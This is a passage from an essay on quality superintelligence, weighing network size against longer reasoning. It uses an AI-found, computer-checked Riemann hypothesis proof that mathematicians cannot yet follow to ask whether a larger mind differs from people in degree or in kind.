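- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, without necessarily being faster or better at the things people can do.

A network with more parameters takes longer to process each token on the same hardware, and Wolfram expects larger brains to react more slowly too. A collective superintelligence doesn't require a larger network, since a developer can create one by running many copies of a small network. If extra size produces any of the three kinds of superintelligence (speed, collective or quality), it is quality superintelligence.

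The entry *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, adds that such a system must think at least as fast as a typical person. A network of 10^17 parameters could probably do so. It could produce up to 40 tokens per second, much faster than speech, if it ran on enough of the chips that Wright and colleagues use as an example and communication between the chips added little delay.

Quality would have to bring a large advantage, though, because the same computation could provide more of the other two forms instead. A dense network of 10^17 parameters uses as much arithmetic for one token as Kimi K3 uses for almost a million. If only 4% of the larger network's parameters were active, the ratio would still be about 38,000. K3 could use those tokens for a long chain of reasoning or divide them among many copies. The larger network is the better choice only for problems where one of its tokens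 achieves more than all of those K3 tokens.

Size may not be the main source of a mind's quality. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same title, Bostrom (2009) suggests that better architecture and algorithms could matter more than processing power and memory.

### Proofs that people can check but not follow

People can now verify some mathematical results without understanding them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Mathematicians have formalised proofs of the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, among others, but people already understood the main ideas of those proofs.

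The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked before people understood it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code, which no human has read through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000. Reading it at ten pages a day would take 16 years.

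De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should contain ideas that mathematicians can grasp and share. One reason is that a reader who follows a proof doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao lists the stages a proof goes through: finding it, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. AI has greatly sped up the first two, but the last two still depend on people.

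There are several reasons to think this is a difference of degree, although it looks like one of kind. The proof's length may come from a wasteful search rather than a deep idea. Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary and expects a massive simplification, probably soon. He can already outline the strategy, which adapts an argument that the mathematician Stepanov used on a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, with a new substitute for a step that doesn't work for whole numbers.

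People have already understood other proofs found with a lot of help from AI. In September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that, in the equations for several kinds of fluid, a smooth outside force can make the flow become infinite in a finite time. Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas over the phone, and summed up the strategy in a paragraph. It builds the flow by adding finer and finer ripples, and the larger-scale motion amplifies each ripple until it takes over. Two months later, Alpöge and Buckmaster helped prove two more results on fluids, which were announced on the same day as the Riemann proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the three by how well people understood them. One fluid result had a readable proof, the other had a paper that still needed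 to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof existed only as code.

*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, sorts the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of its links joined steps in different fields. This fits Wolfram's expectation that a larger mind would connect distant subjects. But Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof, and a team of specialists could cover 12 fields between them. The sorting was also automatic and rather rough. The model was probably smaller than a brain, so its breadth is more likely to come from the amount of text it was trained on than from its size.

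### Telling a difference of degree from a difference of kind

With enough time, good notes and a clear explanation, people can master a larger mind's idea if that mind differs from theirs only in degree, but not if it differs in kind. Apes that live among people for years without learning arithmetic show what a difference in kind might be like for the smaller mind.

The best test of whether people can understand the Riemann proof would be whether mathematicians can use its method to prove something new without AI, which is stricter than asking them to repeat a summary. One success would show that they can understand it. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because the explanation they were given might be bad. The case for a difference in kind would grow only slowly, if specialists kept failing for years with the best explanations an AI could write while AI systems kept using the method.

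The explanation would also have to match the proof that the computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They showed that the code doesn't correspond to the written proof released with it. Mathematicians who understood the written proof would therefore not have understood the argument in the code.

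Experiments on networks could give a clearer answer, because researchers can control a network's size and training. They could train a small network and a much larger one on the same data, then let the small one reason for longer and keep notes. If the small network caught up after a hundred times as many steps, the larger one's advantage on those problems would be speed. If its results levelled off well below the larger network's, extra time would not make up for its smaller size.

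The small network might be large enough for the missing ability but have failed to learn it, as happened in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The researchers would also need to train it on the larger network's solutions. If it still failed on new problems of the same kind, however long it reasoned, that would be good evidence that the ability requires a larger network.
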